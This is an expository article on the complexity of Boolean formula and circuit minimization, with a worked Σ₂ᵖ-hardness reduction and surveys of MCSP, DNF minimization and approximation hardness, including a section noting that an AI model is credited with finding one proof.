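Without the η inside δ, the formula would be τ ∨ (r ∧ (¬q ∨ η)). When all tags are true, τ is the OR of all the θ's, which is always true. When some tag is false, η is true, so ¬q ∨ η is true. The formula would therefore be equivalent to τ ∨ r, which encodes no cover. This is the same shortcut as D ∨ z from 2008. The factor η blocks it by making δ false whenever all the tags are true.

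*The literal ¬q.* Without it, φ would be (η ∧ τ) ∨ (r ∧ η), and one could factor out η to get η ∧ (r ∨ τ). This has only one η, and its size doesn't depend on covers at all. With ¬q, the same factoring leaves

(η ∧ (r ∨ τ)) ∨ (r ∧ ¬q),

which contains r twice and so costs another M. In 2008, u + n light variables y₁, y₂, … had this job. A single heavy q does it without reference to u.

The reduction requires every θᵢ to be satisfiable. If some θᵢ were never true, one could delete pᵢ ∧ θᵢ from τ and use the saved size for an extra literal in the bracket. For example, take a, ¬a and c ∧ ¬c as the three formulas, with k = 1. No single one of them is always true, so the answer should be "no". Here b = 4, W = 5, M = 50 and K = 139. Deleting the third part of τ leaves a formula for δ of weighted size 27, and a bracket with ¬p₁ and ¬p₂ brings the total to 27 + 100 + 10 = 137. This is below K, so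 the reduction would wrongly give "yes". For a DNF, satisfiability is easy to check in advance.

### A worked instance

Let θ₁ = a, θ₂ = ¬a and θ₃ = c, with k = 2. The first two formulas form a cover, since a ∨ ¬a is always true. Here n = 3 and b = 3, which gives W = 4, M = 40 and

K = 80 + (6 + 2) · 4 + 3 = 115.

The formula is

φ = [(¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) ∧ (p₁a ∨ p₂¬a ∨ p₃c)] ∨ [r ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃)].

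| Part | Weighted size in φ | After using the cover {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| η inside δ | 12 | 12 |
| τ | 15 | 15 |
| r and ¬q | 80 | 80 |
| tags in the bracket | 12 | 8 |
| total | 119 | 115 |

The smaller formula omits ¬p₃ from the bracket. This could change the output only when r, q, p₁ and p₂ are true and p₃ is false. In that case, the first part of the formula is true, because p₃ is false and one of p₁a and p₂¬a is true. So the two formulas are equivalent, and the smaller one meets the bound exactly.

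For k = 1, the bound drops to 80 + 7 · 4 + 3 = 111. None of a, ¬a and c is always true, so no formula should meet this bound, and the proof below shows that none does. Even this small example expands to a formula with 119 literal occurrences on 94 variables, whose truth table has about 2 × 10²⁸ rows.

### From a cover to a small formula

In general, suppose that some k or fewer of the θ's form a cover, and let η′ be the OR of the literals ¬pᵢ for the tags of the cover. The small formula is

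ψ = δ ∨ (r ∧ (¬q ∨ η′)).

Its weighted size is at most K, the sum of 2nW + b for δ, 2M for r and q, and kW for η′. It is equivalent to φ by the argument already given. Dropping literals from an OR can only make the output false where it was true. This would require r, q and all tags of the cover to be true and some other tag to be false, but δ is true in that case, so the output does not change.

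### From a small formula to a cover

Let ψ be any formula equivalent to φ with weighted size at most K, and assume every NOT is directly in front of a variable. As in the previous section, the proof follows a heavy variable to the top of ψ. Several steps are simpler here because q is heavy too.

1. *r and q occur once each.* When all the tags are true, δ and η are false, so φ computes r ∧ ¬q. Hence ψ must contain r without a NOT and q with one. A third occurrence of either would bring the total to at least 3M, which is more than K because (2n + k)W + b is less than M.

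2. *The side formulas.* As before, call the subformulas that join the path from r to the top gate γ at OR gates and σ at AND gates. Whenever switching r changes the output, every γ is false and every σ is true. In φ, switching r changes the output exactly when δ is false and ¬q ∨ η is true.

3. *Every γ is false whenever δ is false.* Step 2 proves this except when q and all the tags are true. Take such an assignment. The output is false even if r is true, so some σ must be false. Suppose some γ were true. Now set q to false. The formula δ is still false, and ¬q ∨ η has become true, so by step 2 every γ is false and every σ is true. Both the γ and the σ in question have changed their values, although only q was switched. Each of them would have to contain q, but q occurs only once.

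4. *Rewriting ψ.* Let α be the OR of all the γ's and β the AND of all the σ's. Then ψ is equivalent to

   α ∨ (r ∧ β).

If some γ is true, then δ is true by step 3, so ψ is true, and α is true as well. The case in which every γ is false works as in the previous section, and the weighted size again stays the same.

5. *α contains every tag twice.* With r false, φ computes δ, so α must compute δ too. To see that pᵢ must occur in α without a NOT, set all other tags to false and choose an assignment that makes θᵢ true. Switching pᵢ from false to true then turns δ from false to true. To see that ¬pᵢ must also occur, set all other tags to true and make one of the other θ's true. Now the same switch turns δ from true to false, because η becomes false. The tags in α therefore weigh at least 2nW.

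6. *β contains at most k tags.* Subtracting 2M for r and q and 2nW for the tags in α leaves at most kW + b. Since b is less than W, this is less than (k + 1)W, so there is no room for a tag number k + 1.

7. *These tags mark a cover.* Suppose that the θ's whose tags occur in β don't form a cover. Then some assignment to the variables of the θ's makes all of them false. Extend it by setting the tags in β to true, all other tags to false, and q and r to true. At least one tag is false, because k < n, so η is true and φ is true. But τ is false, since the only θ's with true tags are false. So δ and α are false, and the output can only come from r ∧ β, which means that β is true. Now set the remaining tags to true. None of them occurs in β, so β is still true, and so is ψ. But now η is false and q is true, so φ is false. This contradicts the equivalence of ψ and φ. ∎

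The variables of the θ's weigh only 1 each, and β may contain some of them. Unlike the v's in the 2008 proof, they need no extra weight, because the two assignments compared in step 7 give all these variables the same values and differ only in the tags.

In the worked instance with k = 1, if a formula had weighted size at most 111, step 6 would leave β at most one tag, and step 7 would make the corresponding formula (a, ¬a, or c) true on every assignment. None of these is, so no formula has weighted size at most 111. The minimum is exactly 115. Besides the tags, α must contain a, ¬a and c, because δ computes these when just one of the three tags is true. So α has weight at least 24 + 3 = 27, β needs at least two tags of weight 4, and r and q add 80, which gives 27 + 8 + 80 = 115.

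The proof also shows how to turn a small formula for the expanded φ back into a cover in polynomial time. One undoes the expansion as in the weighting lemma, then walks from r to the top and lists the tags found in the σ's.

### Where the unknown size went

Nobody knows how to compute the minimum weighted size of δ efficiently, and the same was true of D in 2008. The θ's may have much shorter descriptions, and the best formula for δ may combine them in unexpected ways. But the minimum for δ is at least 2nW, by step 5, and at most 2nW + b, because δ itself has that size, so only an amount between 0 and b is uncertain.

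If the smallest cover has κ members, the minimum for φ therefore lies between 2M + (2n + κ)W and 2M + (2n + κ)W + b. Each additional member moves this range up by W, which is b + 1, so ranges for different κ never overlap. A bound at the top of the range for k separates the yes-instances from the no-instances, wherever the minimum lies within its range. In the worked instance, the range for κ = 2 runs from 112 to 115.

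| | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that remains when the heavy variable is false | D | δ |
| Its minimum weighted size | u, found with the oracle | between 2nW and 2nW + b |
| Weight of one literal of the cover | 1 | b + 1 |
| Questions to MEE | about log₂ s, then one more | one |

Heavier literals alone would not have been enough, because in the 2008 construction an xᵢ could occur many times in a smallest formula for D or not at all, and its weight would have multiplied that uncertainty. δ fixes the count at two for each tag. The factor η forces one occurrence, τ forces the other, and δ as written contains no more.

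### Who found the proof, and who has checked it

Jaakkola, the note's only named author, credits the discovery of the proof to an AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1. Other models, including Opus 5.5, helped to rewrite it. GPT-Sol-6.1 is presumably GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on September 29, four weeks before the note (Schenck, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, 2026). Opus 5.5 is presumably the model that Anthropic released a week earlier (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model.

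Buchfuhrer and Umans had already used most of the tools in the new proof: weights, a variable too heavy to occur twice, and lower bounds that only count which variables must occur. They lacked a way to arrange these tools so that the unknown part stayed small. The new arrangement is short enough to check by hand, which matters more here than the reputation of whoever found it.

As of early December 2026, no follow-up paper or computer-checked version seems to have appeared. A complete formal proof would take more work than the length of the argument suggests. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains why, using a classic proof that places a class of problems solvable by randomized algorithms in Σ₂ᵖ. Claude could formalize the probabilistic core of that proof without much trouble in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The laborious part was proving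 that a Turing machine can evaluate a simple expression in polynomial time, which no paper would bother to prove. For Jaakkola's theorem, the seven steps above should be the easy part, since they concern only formulas and assignments. A full formalization would also need to cover the running time of the translation and the chain of reductions leading to the covering problem.

### What the construction does not reach

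The theorem is about formulas of unlimited depth, but the same reduction works for every fixed depth of six or more. The small formula built from a cover has six alternating layers of ANDs and ORs, and expansion adds no layers because the copies merge into existing gates. In the other direction, if no formula of any depth meets the bound, then no formula of a fixed depth does. For depths three, four and five, the small formula as written has too many layers, so those cases still rely on the Turing reduction from 2008.

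The reduction can't show that rough minimization is hard, because the weights that make the proof work also make φ nearly optimal from the start. Every equivalent formula weighs at least (8n + 3)W, and φ weighs less than (9n + 3)W, so φ is never more than an eighth above the minimum. An algorithm that returned its input unchanged would come that close to the minimum on all these instances.

The argument does not work for circuits. η has to appear twice in the formula φ, and a cover saves weight by shortening the second copy. A circuit can compute η once and wire the result to both places, so there is no second copy to shorten. The lower bound also fails, because in a circuit r may have many paths to the top and α and β may share gates, so one can no longer add up what each of them contributes to the total.

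## What is known about circuits and truth tables?

The completeness proofs so far cover only formulas, but chips consist of circuits. The corresponding question is whether a given circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates has an equivalent one with at most k gates. Papers differ on whether NOT gates count, and *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) uses both conventions. Here only two-input gates count and constants are free, so a circuit of size 0 outputs a constant or a single literal.

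### A circuit as the input

Circuit minimization is in Σ₂ᵖ for the same reason as MEE. The answer is yes exactly when there exists a circuit with at most k gates that agrees with the given circuit for all assignments.

Circuit minimization is also coNP-hard, so the same limit on certificates applies. The proof is the one used for MEE, with two new variables instead of one. The formula φ ∧ y₁ ∧ y₂ has an equivalent circuit with no gates exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, because any satisfying assignment to φ leaves y₁ ∧ y₂, which needs a gate.

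This leaves a gap between coNP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ, and the methods that closed it for formulas fail for circuits. Both completeness proofs for MEE make a variable add more to a formula's size by replacing it with an AND of copies. With 1,000 copies, using the variable ten times takes 10,000 literals in a formula, but a circuit can build the AND once, with 999 gates, and wire the result to all ten places. Weights therefore can't force a variable to occur only once in a circuit, and the rest of the argument requires a single path from that variable to the output.

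Adding up the sizes of separate parts also fails for circuits, though it works for formulas. Let f be a function that isn't constant, and let x and y be separate blocks of variables. The smallest formula for f(x) ∨ f(y) is exactly twice as large as the smallest formula for f. Fixing y so that f(y) is false leaves a formula for f(x), so there must be at least as many x-literals as in a smallest formula for f, and the same holds for the y-literals. This argument doesn't work for circuits because a gate can depend on both blocks. Dietmar Uhlig proved in the 1970s that for most functions of many variables, one circuit can compute both f(x) and f(y) with hardly more gates than f(x) needs alone.

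Buchfuhrer listed the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of the circuit version as open in 2008. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of theoretical results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, does not include it among its titles.

### The truth table as the input

Now suppose the input is a truth table, which lists the function's output on every assignment. For 20 variables the table has 1,048,576 rows and fills 131 kilobytes at one bit per row. Checking a 100-gate circuit against it takes about 100 million gate evaluations, which a computer can do quickly. For 40 variables the table would fill 137 gigabytes, and for 100 variables it would be too large to store.

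The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) asks whether the function in a given truth table has a circuit with at most k gates. With n variables, the table has N = 2ⁿ rows. Every function has a DNF with at most N terms of n literals each, and therefore a circuit with at most nN gates, so a certificate never needs to be larger. A checker can evaluate the circuit on all N rows in time polynomial in N, so MCSP is in NP. A smaller circuit that passes this check disproves a claim of minimality without a separate proof of equivalence.

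The check is no faster than it was before. It counts as efficient only because the input has become exponentially longer.

| Input | Smallest DNF | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| a DNF or a circuit, respectively | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | in Σ₂ᵖ and coNP-hard |
| the full truth table | NP-complete | in NP; completeness unproved |

The longer input also allows a search algorithm more time, but not enough to try every circuit. There are roughly 2 to the power s log s circuits with s gates, once s is at least n. Trying them all takes time polynomial in 2ⁿ only while s stays below about n / log n, but a function that depends on all n variables needs at least n − 1 gates. Shannon showed in 1949, by counting circuits, that almost all functions need far more, on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 52,000 for n = 20.

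An algorithm for MCSP might also answer "yes" without producing a circuit. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, stress that recognizing that data has a short description does not automatically give a way to find it. For NP-complete problems, deciding whether a solution exists and finding one are equally hard up to polynomial factors, because an oracle for the decision problem can be used to construct a solution. Nobody knows whether this is true of MCSP.

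### Finding the smallest DNF for a table

The truth-table problem for DNFs is NP-complete. William Masek proved this in the 1970s with a long reduction from circuit satisfiability that he never published. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a much simpler proof in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, measuring size by the number of terms.

Finding a smallest DNF is a covering problem. There are only 3ⁿ non-contradictory terms, because each variable occurs plainly, negated or not at all. This number is less than N², so an algorithm can list all the prime implicants and record which rows each one covers. A smallest DNF is a smallest selection of prime implicants that covers every row with output 1. The hardness proof has to do the reverse and turn an arbitrary covering problem into a truth table without making the table too long.

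The reduction starts from an NP-complete version of set cover. The elements fall into three blocks, each available set contains one element from each block, and the question is whether m of the sets cover every element. Allender and colleagues give each element a short code, because the natural encoding, with one variable per element, would need a table with about 10¹⁸ rows for just 60 elements. Each code has q bits, exactly half of which are 1. An element's vector has 3q bits, with its code in the part for its block and zeros elsewhere. A set's vector has a 1 wherever the vector of any of its three elements does.

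With q = 4 there are six codes, enough for six elements. If elements 1, 3 and 5 are in different blocks and have the codes 1100, 1001 and 0101, the set {1, 3, 5} has the vector 1100 1001 0101. One vector lies below another if it has 1s only where the other does. Only the vectors of elements 1, 3 and 5 lie below the set's vector, because a code never lies below a different code with the same number of 1s. For 60 elements, q = 8 is enough, which gives 24 variables and about 17 million rows. In general, the table's length is polynomial in the number of elements.

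The codes define a partial function f, whose truth table has a star wherever either output is acceptable. The table has a 1 for the elements' vectors, a star for every other vector that lies below some set's vector, and a 0 everywhere else.

- *From a cover to a DNF.* For each chosen set, take the AND of ¬xⱼ over all positions j where its vector has a 0. This term is true exactly on the vectors below the set's vector, so m sets give m terms.
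- *From a DNF to a cover.* For each term, take the vector with the most 1s that makes it true. Since f is not 0 there, this vector lies below that of some set, and one chooses that set. Every element's vector that makes the term true lies below the set's vector too, so the element belongs to the set.

The last step removes the stars. It goes back to James Gimpel and uses two new variables, y₁ and y₂. The new function g is 1 if y₁ = y₂ = 1 and f is 1 or a star. For each star row x, g is also 1 on one more row, where y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 if x has an odd number of 1s, and y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1 if the number is even. Everywhere else, g is 0.

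No term can cover two of these additional rows. If their y-values differ, the term contains neither y₁ nor y₂, so it is also true when both are 0, where g is 0. If their y-values agree, the two x's have the same parity and so differ in at least two bits. The term would stay true if one of those bits were flipped, but the parity would no longer match the y-values, so g would be 0. A term that covers an additional row also cannot cover a row where f is 1, because it would then cover that row with the wrong y-values too, where g is 0. With s stars, g therefore needs exactly s more terms than f. Since s is known in advance, this completes the reduction.

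NP-completeness also implies that some true statements of the form "no DNF with at most k terms has this truth table" have no short certificate, unless NP = coNP.

### Why a hardness proof for MCSP is difficult

Weak lower bounds were enough for the reductions to MEE, but Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that a reduction from SAT to MCSP would need much stronger ones. The argument is easiest to follow when the length of the truth table and the bound k depend only on the length m of the formula.

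The table has polynomially many rows in m, so its function has only about log m variables. Call their number n. If k is at most a fixed power of n, exhaustive search over circuits takes time 2 to a power of log m, and SAT would be far easier than theorists believe. If k is larger, give the reduction a long formula that is obviously unsatisfiable, such as one that contains x ∧ ¬x as a conjunct. The output has to be the table of a function that no circuit with k gates computes. The reduction would therefore construct, in time exponential in n, an explicit function without polynomial-size circuits. (If SAT really were so easy, such a function would exist anyway, because one could then search for the first truth table that has no small circuit.)

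Theorists believe that such functions exist in EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2 raised to a fixed power of the input length, but nobody has proved it. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, cite this result as a good reason for the lack of NP-hardness proofs. For functions in NP, the best lower bound that Carmosino and colleagues report is about 5n gates. For n = 20 that would be 100 gates, while a typical function needs about 52,000.

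Murray and Williams, in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (2015), extended the obstacle to all polynomial-time many-one reductions. If MCSP is NP-hard under such reductions, then EXP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time. This is also almost certainly true but unproved. These theorems show only that a hardness proof would settle other long-standing questions, so they are not evidence that MCSP is easy.

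This obstacle doesn't arise when the input is a circuit. The reduction then outputs a circuit and a bound k below its size, and for a no-instance it must guarantee only that every equivalent circuit has more than k gates. The required lower bound is never larger than the input, so a weak one could suffice, as it did for formulas.

Murray and Williams also consider nondeterministic circuits, which accept an input if some setting of extra guess bits makes the output true. Even with the full truth table, such a circuit isn't easy to check, because every guess has to fail on each row with output 0. The minimization problem again has the form "there is a circuit such that for all guesses", and a proof that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard would imply that some problem in EXP has no polynomial-size circuits.

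Cryptography provides good evidence that MCSP is not in P. Jackman (2026), in *simple circuit extensions XOR PTIME*, cites Kabanets and Cai for showing that a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. From one-way functions, cryptographers can build functions that have small circuits but whose truth tables look random to every efficient algorithm. A truly random table almost always needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, so a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP could tell the two apart.

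### Variants with hardness proofs

Several versions of the problem are hard, and the proofs differ in what they assume. Rahul Ilango and Shuichi Hirahara did most of the work after Masek, some of it with Igor Oliveira, Bruno Loff and Rahul Santhanam. In the table, a quasi-polynomial-time reduction is one that takes time 2^((log N)^c) for some constant c.

| Version, with a truth table as input | Result | What it rests on |
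|---|---|---|
| DNFs | NP-complete (Masek, 1979) | no assumption |
| ORs of ANDs of parity gates | NP-complete (Hirahara, Oliveira and Santhanam, 2018) | no assumption |
| circuits for functions with several outputs | NP-hard (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) | randomized reduction |
| formulas of constant depth | NP-hard (Ilango, 2020) | randomized quasi-polynomial-time reduction |
| circuits for partial functions | not in P (Ilango, 2020) | exponential-time hypothesis |
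| circuits for partial functions | NP-hard (Hirahara, 2022) | randomized reduction |
| formulas of any depth | not in P (Ilango, 2021) | exponential-time hypothesis |

The exponential-time hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so the two results that assume it no longer support their conclusions. This matters little for partial functions, because Hirahara's theorem doesn't need the hypothesis. The table lists no such replacement for the result on formulas of any depth. Its conclusion could still be true, because the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Computational Complexity points out.

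### From partial to total functions

Hirahara gives a small example of a partial function, whose outputs for the assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, \*, 1 and \*. Replacing both stars with 1 gives x₁ ∨ x₂, which needs one gate, while replacing them with 0 and 1, in that order, gives x₁, which needs none. A table with s stars has 2ˢ completions, and the hardness proofs rely on the difficulty of choosing among them.

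For DNFs, Gimpel's step converts stars into a known number of extra terms. A similar conversion for circuits would, together with Hirahara's theorem, prove MCSP NP-hard under randomized reductions. Gimpel's construction doesn't work for circuits because it relies on each additional row needing its own term, and a circuit can compute the parity of x once and use it for all the rows.

Ilango suggested applying the method of the 2020 proof directly to total functions. The method starts from a function f whose smallest circuits are completely understood, and tests whether a truth table describes what Carmosino and colleagues call a simple extension of f. This is a function g that has m extra variables, depends on all its variables, becomes f under some setting of the extra ones, and needs exactly m more gates than f. It can't need fewer than m more, because fixing m variables on which a circuit's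 output depends always removes at least m gates. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ y) is a simple extension of x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, because it needs three gates instead of two and setting y = 1 turns it back into the OR.

Given the truth table of g, a direct search can check every condition for g to be a simple extension of f except the number of gates, which one call to an MCSP oracle can check. So if simple extensions of some suitable f were hard to recognize, MCSP would be hard too.

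Ilango used OR as f. The question is then hard under the exponential-time hypothesis if the truth table contains stars (unspecified entries). It is easy without stars because the smallest circuits for OR and its simple extensions use each variable only once, and efficient algorithms can recognize functions with such circuits.

Carmosino and colleagues studied the next candidate, the parity of n variables, and proved that its smallest circuits always consist of n − 1 blocks, each computing the parity of two bits or its negation with three gates. They then gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recognizes parity's simple extensions, so parity doesn't work either. The algorithm applies to every function whose smallest circuits have linear size, are few enough to list and feed each gate's output to a bounded number of places. The most promising remaining candidate is the multiplexer, which uses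 some of its inputs as an address to select one of the others. Its best known circuits reuse some parts many times, but the known lower and upper bounds on its size, 2(n − 1) and about 2n + √n, differ, so nobody knows what its smallest circuits look like. The aim was also to prove hardness under the exponential-time hypothesis, but such a proof would now need a different assumption.

### Monotone circuits and implicit tables

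MCSP is known to reduce to its version for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. The monotone version is therefore at least as hard as MCSP, and its hardness might be easier to prove. As of July 2026, Cavalar and colleagues still described proving it NP-hard as a goal.

Their own theorem concerns a list of labeled examples instead of a full truth table. A certificate is still easy to check, one example at a time. Let N be the length of the list, n the number of input bits, and c > 1 any constant. They assumed the randomized exponential-time hypothesis, which says that even randomized algorithms for 3-SAT need exponential time. Under this assumption, they proved that no algorithm running in time N to the power o(log N) can distinguish lists that some monotone formula of size n fits from lists that no monotone circuit of size nᶜ fits.

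The proof translates a 3-SAT formula F into the statement that F has a refutation of a certain restricted form. If F is satisfiable, this statement has a shallow disproof. If F is unsatisfiable, every disproof is extremely complex. A lifting theorem then converts the complexity of disproofs into the size of monotone circuits.

Three months later, this theorem's hypothesis was refuted too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider describes the new satisfiability algorithm as deterministic, so it refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis as well. Szeider calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it won't speed up any minimization software. But much of the theorem seems recoverable. The translation turns a formula on n variables into an instance of size about 2 to the power √n. If 3-SAT needs time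 2 to the power n^0.6, distinguishing the two cases would still take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm is far too slow to rule that out.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also studied what kind of reduction could prove MCSP NP-hard. A Levin reduction maps instances and also translates certificates in both directions, and most familiar NP-completeness proofs provide one. Carmosino and colleagues report that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, randomized Levin reductions can't prove NP-completeness for the gap version of MCSP, in which an algorithm only has to distinguish functions with small circuits from those that need much larger ones. Hirahara's method for partial functions seems to need only such reductions, so extending it to total functions may require a new idea.

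*Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) shows that other reductions can succeed where these fail. The input to its problem is a circuit that generates random examples (x, f(x)) and can produce every x. The task is to distinguish functions f that have small circuits from functions that even much larger circuits cannot approximate. Under one assumption from cryptography and one about the lengths of proofs of tautologies, this problem is NP-hard, but not under randomized Levin reductions. The paper also reports that Hirahara and Ilango proved in 2025 that MCSP itself is NP-hard, even to approximate within a constant factor, under quasi-polynomial-time reductions and seemingly much stronger assumptions.

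The implicit problem is closer to the circuit version than to MCSP, because its input can be exponentially shorter than the truth table. Any circuit for f yields a generator that chooses x at random and outputs it with f(x). The exact form of the implicit problem is therefore at least as hard as minimizing a given circuit. But the hardness result doesn't carry over to circuit minimization, because a generator may produce examples of f without giving an efficient way to compute f on a chosen x.

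In June 2026, Loff, Sherif and colleagues, in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, still described the NP-hardness of MCSP as a common conjecture, proved only in restricted cases or under assumptions. The October 2026 index of OpenAI's results lists no title on the question either, so it appears to have been open at that time. A smaller circuit refutes a claim that a given circuit is minimal for its truth table, whether or not MCSP is NP-hard. But without a proof that MCSP is NP-complete, nobody can rule out, even assuming NP ≠ coNP, that every correct claim of minimality also has a short certificate.

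## Is it easier to certify that a formula is nearly minimal?

Chip designers can usually tolerate a formula that is somewhat too large, so it might be enough to guarantee that no equivalent formula is, say, less than half the size. This means ruling out fewer formulas than exact minimality requires, but for DNFs it is about as hard to certify, even if the allowed size factor is far above two. For unrestricted formulas, second-level hardness is known only for factors close to one.

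### Approximation and gaps

A formula is within a factor r of the minimum if its size is at most r times that of the smallest equivalent formula. An algorithm approximates a minimization problem within a factor r if its output is always within a factor r of the minimum. The factor may grow with the input size n. For example, a factor of n^(1/3) is 100 for a DNF with a million literals.

Hardness proofs for approximation use a gap version of the problem. The answer is "yes" if the minimum size is at most k and "no" if it is more than rk, and either answer is acceptable in between. An algorithm that approximates the minimum within a factor r solves the gap version, because its output has size at most rk in a yes-instance and more than rk in a no-instance. If every problem in Σ₂ᵖ has a many-one reduction to the gap version, the minimization problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within r.

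Gap hardness also limits which DNFs can be certified as nearly minimal. Suppose that every DNF E had an equivalent DNF F with a short certificate that F is within a factor r of the minimum size, and that a polynomial-time checker with a SAT oracle could verify it. Then every no-instance of the gap problem would also have a certificate. The checker would confirm that F is equivalent to E, larger than rk, and within a factor r of the minimum, so the minimum must be larger than k. This would put the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem in Σ₂ᵖ, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Therefore, unless the hierarchy collapses, there is some E for which no equivalent DNF has such a certificate, including the smallest ones.

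### Large savings that are hard to confirm

Part of the difficulty comes from equivalence alone. Take a DNF φ with ℓ literals and add one term made of s new variables:

G = φ ∨ (y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₛ).

If φ is always true, G is equivalent to the constant "true", which has size 0. Otherwise, every formula equivalent to G contains all s of the y's, for the same reason as with a single new variable. With s = 1,000ℓ, G is therefore either within 0.1% of the minimum size or equivalent to the constant "true". A short proof that G is more than twice as large as necessary would also prove that φ is always true. So unless NP = coNP, some formulas are vastly larger than necessary but have no short proof that they are.

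A SAT oracle removes this obstacle with one query. The results below are stronger because they concern the difficulty that remains when equivalence checks are free. (Some difficulty can also remain when equivalence is easy to begin with. Boros and Gruber (2012), in *Hardness Results for Approximate Pure Horn CNF Formulae Minimization*, study a class of formulas whose equivalence a polynomial-time algorithm can decide.)

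### The known factors

Irredundant is the problem of finding the fewest terms of a given DNF that still compute the same function, so it only allows deleting terms. In the table, n is the number of literal occurrences in the input and ε is any positive constant. The factors for Min DNF and Irredundant come from Dick and Umans, who also give the older factors.

| Problem | Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within | Before 2009 |
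|---|---|---|
| Shortest Implicant Core | n^(1−ε) | n^(1−ε) |
| Min DNF, counting literals or terms | n^(1/3−ε) | n^(1/4−ε) |
| Irredundant, counting literals or terms | n^(1/2−ε) | n^(1/4−ε) |

For Shortest Implicant Core, the given implicant C is already within a factor n of optimal, unless the empty set is an implicant. So in the worst case, a polynomial-time algorithm with a SAT oracle can hardly improve on C. Schaefer and Umans list the same factor for Succinct Set Cover and for finding a shortest implicant of an arbitrary formula.

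By contrast, a shortest implicant of a DNF is easy to approximate to within a logarithmic number of literals. By the counting argument in the section on DNFs, some term of a DNF with m terms has at most log₂ m literals outside a shortest implicant. The shortest term is therefore an implicant at most log₂ m literals longer than the shortest implicant. For a million terms, the excess is at most 19 literals, and finding the shortest term takes one pass through the formula. Schaefer and Umans report, however, that getting within (1/3 − ε) log n literals is hard for GC(log² n, coNP), the class for which the exact problem is complete.

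How good an approximation looks also depends on whether one counts the terms deleted or the terms left. If 990 of 1,000 terms are superfluous, an algorithm that deletes 900 of them makes 91% of the possible deletions but leaves 100 terms when 10 would be enough. Schaefer and Umans separately list the maximization version, which counts deletions, as hard to approximate within a factor of n^ε for some constant ε > 0.

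### Where the first gap comes from

The reduction to Shortest Implicant Core in the section on DNFs creates almost no gap. If the original statement is true, n literals suffice, and even if it is false, n + 1 do, because p₁, q₁, p₂, …, pₙ always form an implicant. To get a large gap, Umans changed how a set of literals encodes the choice of u in "there is a u such that for all v". Gharibian and Kempe (2012) describe the construction and adapt it to quantum circuits in *Hardness of approximation for quantum problems*.

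The tool is a disperser, which here is a graph with an exponentially large left side L and a right side R of polynomial size. Every left vertex has only a few neighbors, all in R, but any 2ᵏ left vertices together have at least half of R as neighbors. So fewer than 2ᵏ left vertices can have all their neighbors inside a set containing less than half of R. The number 2ᵏ is also polynomial. The graph must be explicit, meaning that an algorithm can compute any particular neighbor of a left vertex in polynomial time.

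1. *The tree.* Let u have c bits. Arrange L as a complete binary tree whose 2ᶜ leaves are the possible values of u.
2. *The encoding.* A subset S of R encodes u if it contains all neighbors of every vertex on the path from the root to the leaf u.
3. *The circuit.* A circuit W reads S, with one input bit for each vertex of R. If S contains at least half of R, W accepts. Otherwise W decodes S by walking down from the root, entering a vertex only if all its neighbors are in S. Fewer than 2ᵏ vertices pass this test, so the walk is short and ends with a short list of candidates for u. W then runs the original check on each candidate, with a separate block of v-variables for each, and accepts if any check succeeds.
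4. *The gap.* W accepts S for all values of the v-variables if some candidate passes for every v. If every candidate fails for some v, combining these failures makes W reject. A correct u therefore gives an accepted set with at most c + 1 neighborhoods in it. If no u is correct, W accepts only sets with at least half of R.

Suppose that u has 1,000 bits, that every left vertex has 1,000 neighbors, and that R has a billion vertices. In the yes-case about a million vertices are enough, while in the no-case 500 million are needed. The tree is used for decoding. Without it, the list of candidates would still be short, but W would have no quick way to find them among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

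Umans (2006), in *Optimization Problems in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, describes such encodings as error-correcting codes. This construction doesn't need the PCP theorem, which most inapproximability proofs for NP-complete problems rely on. That theorem is about proofs that a checker can verify by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

To turn W into a DNF D, we give every gate of W its own variable and let D be true if some gate variable has the wrong value for its inputs or if the output variable is true. For an AND gate g with inputs a and b, the terms for a wrong value are g¬a, g¬b and ¬gab, so three literals per term are enough. Let C consist of the input variables for R. A subset of C is an implicant of D exactly if, for all v, W accepts the corresponding set and every larger set. W accepts the larger sets whenever it accepts the corresponding set, because adding vertices to an accepted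 set never makes W reject it.

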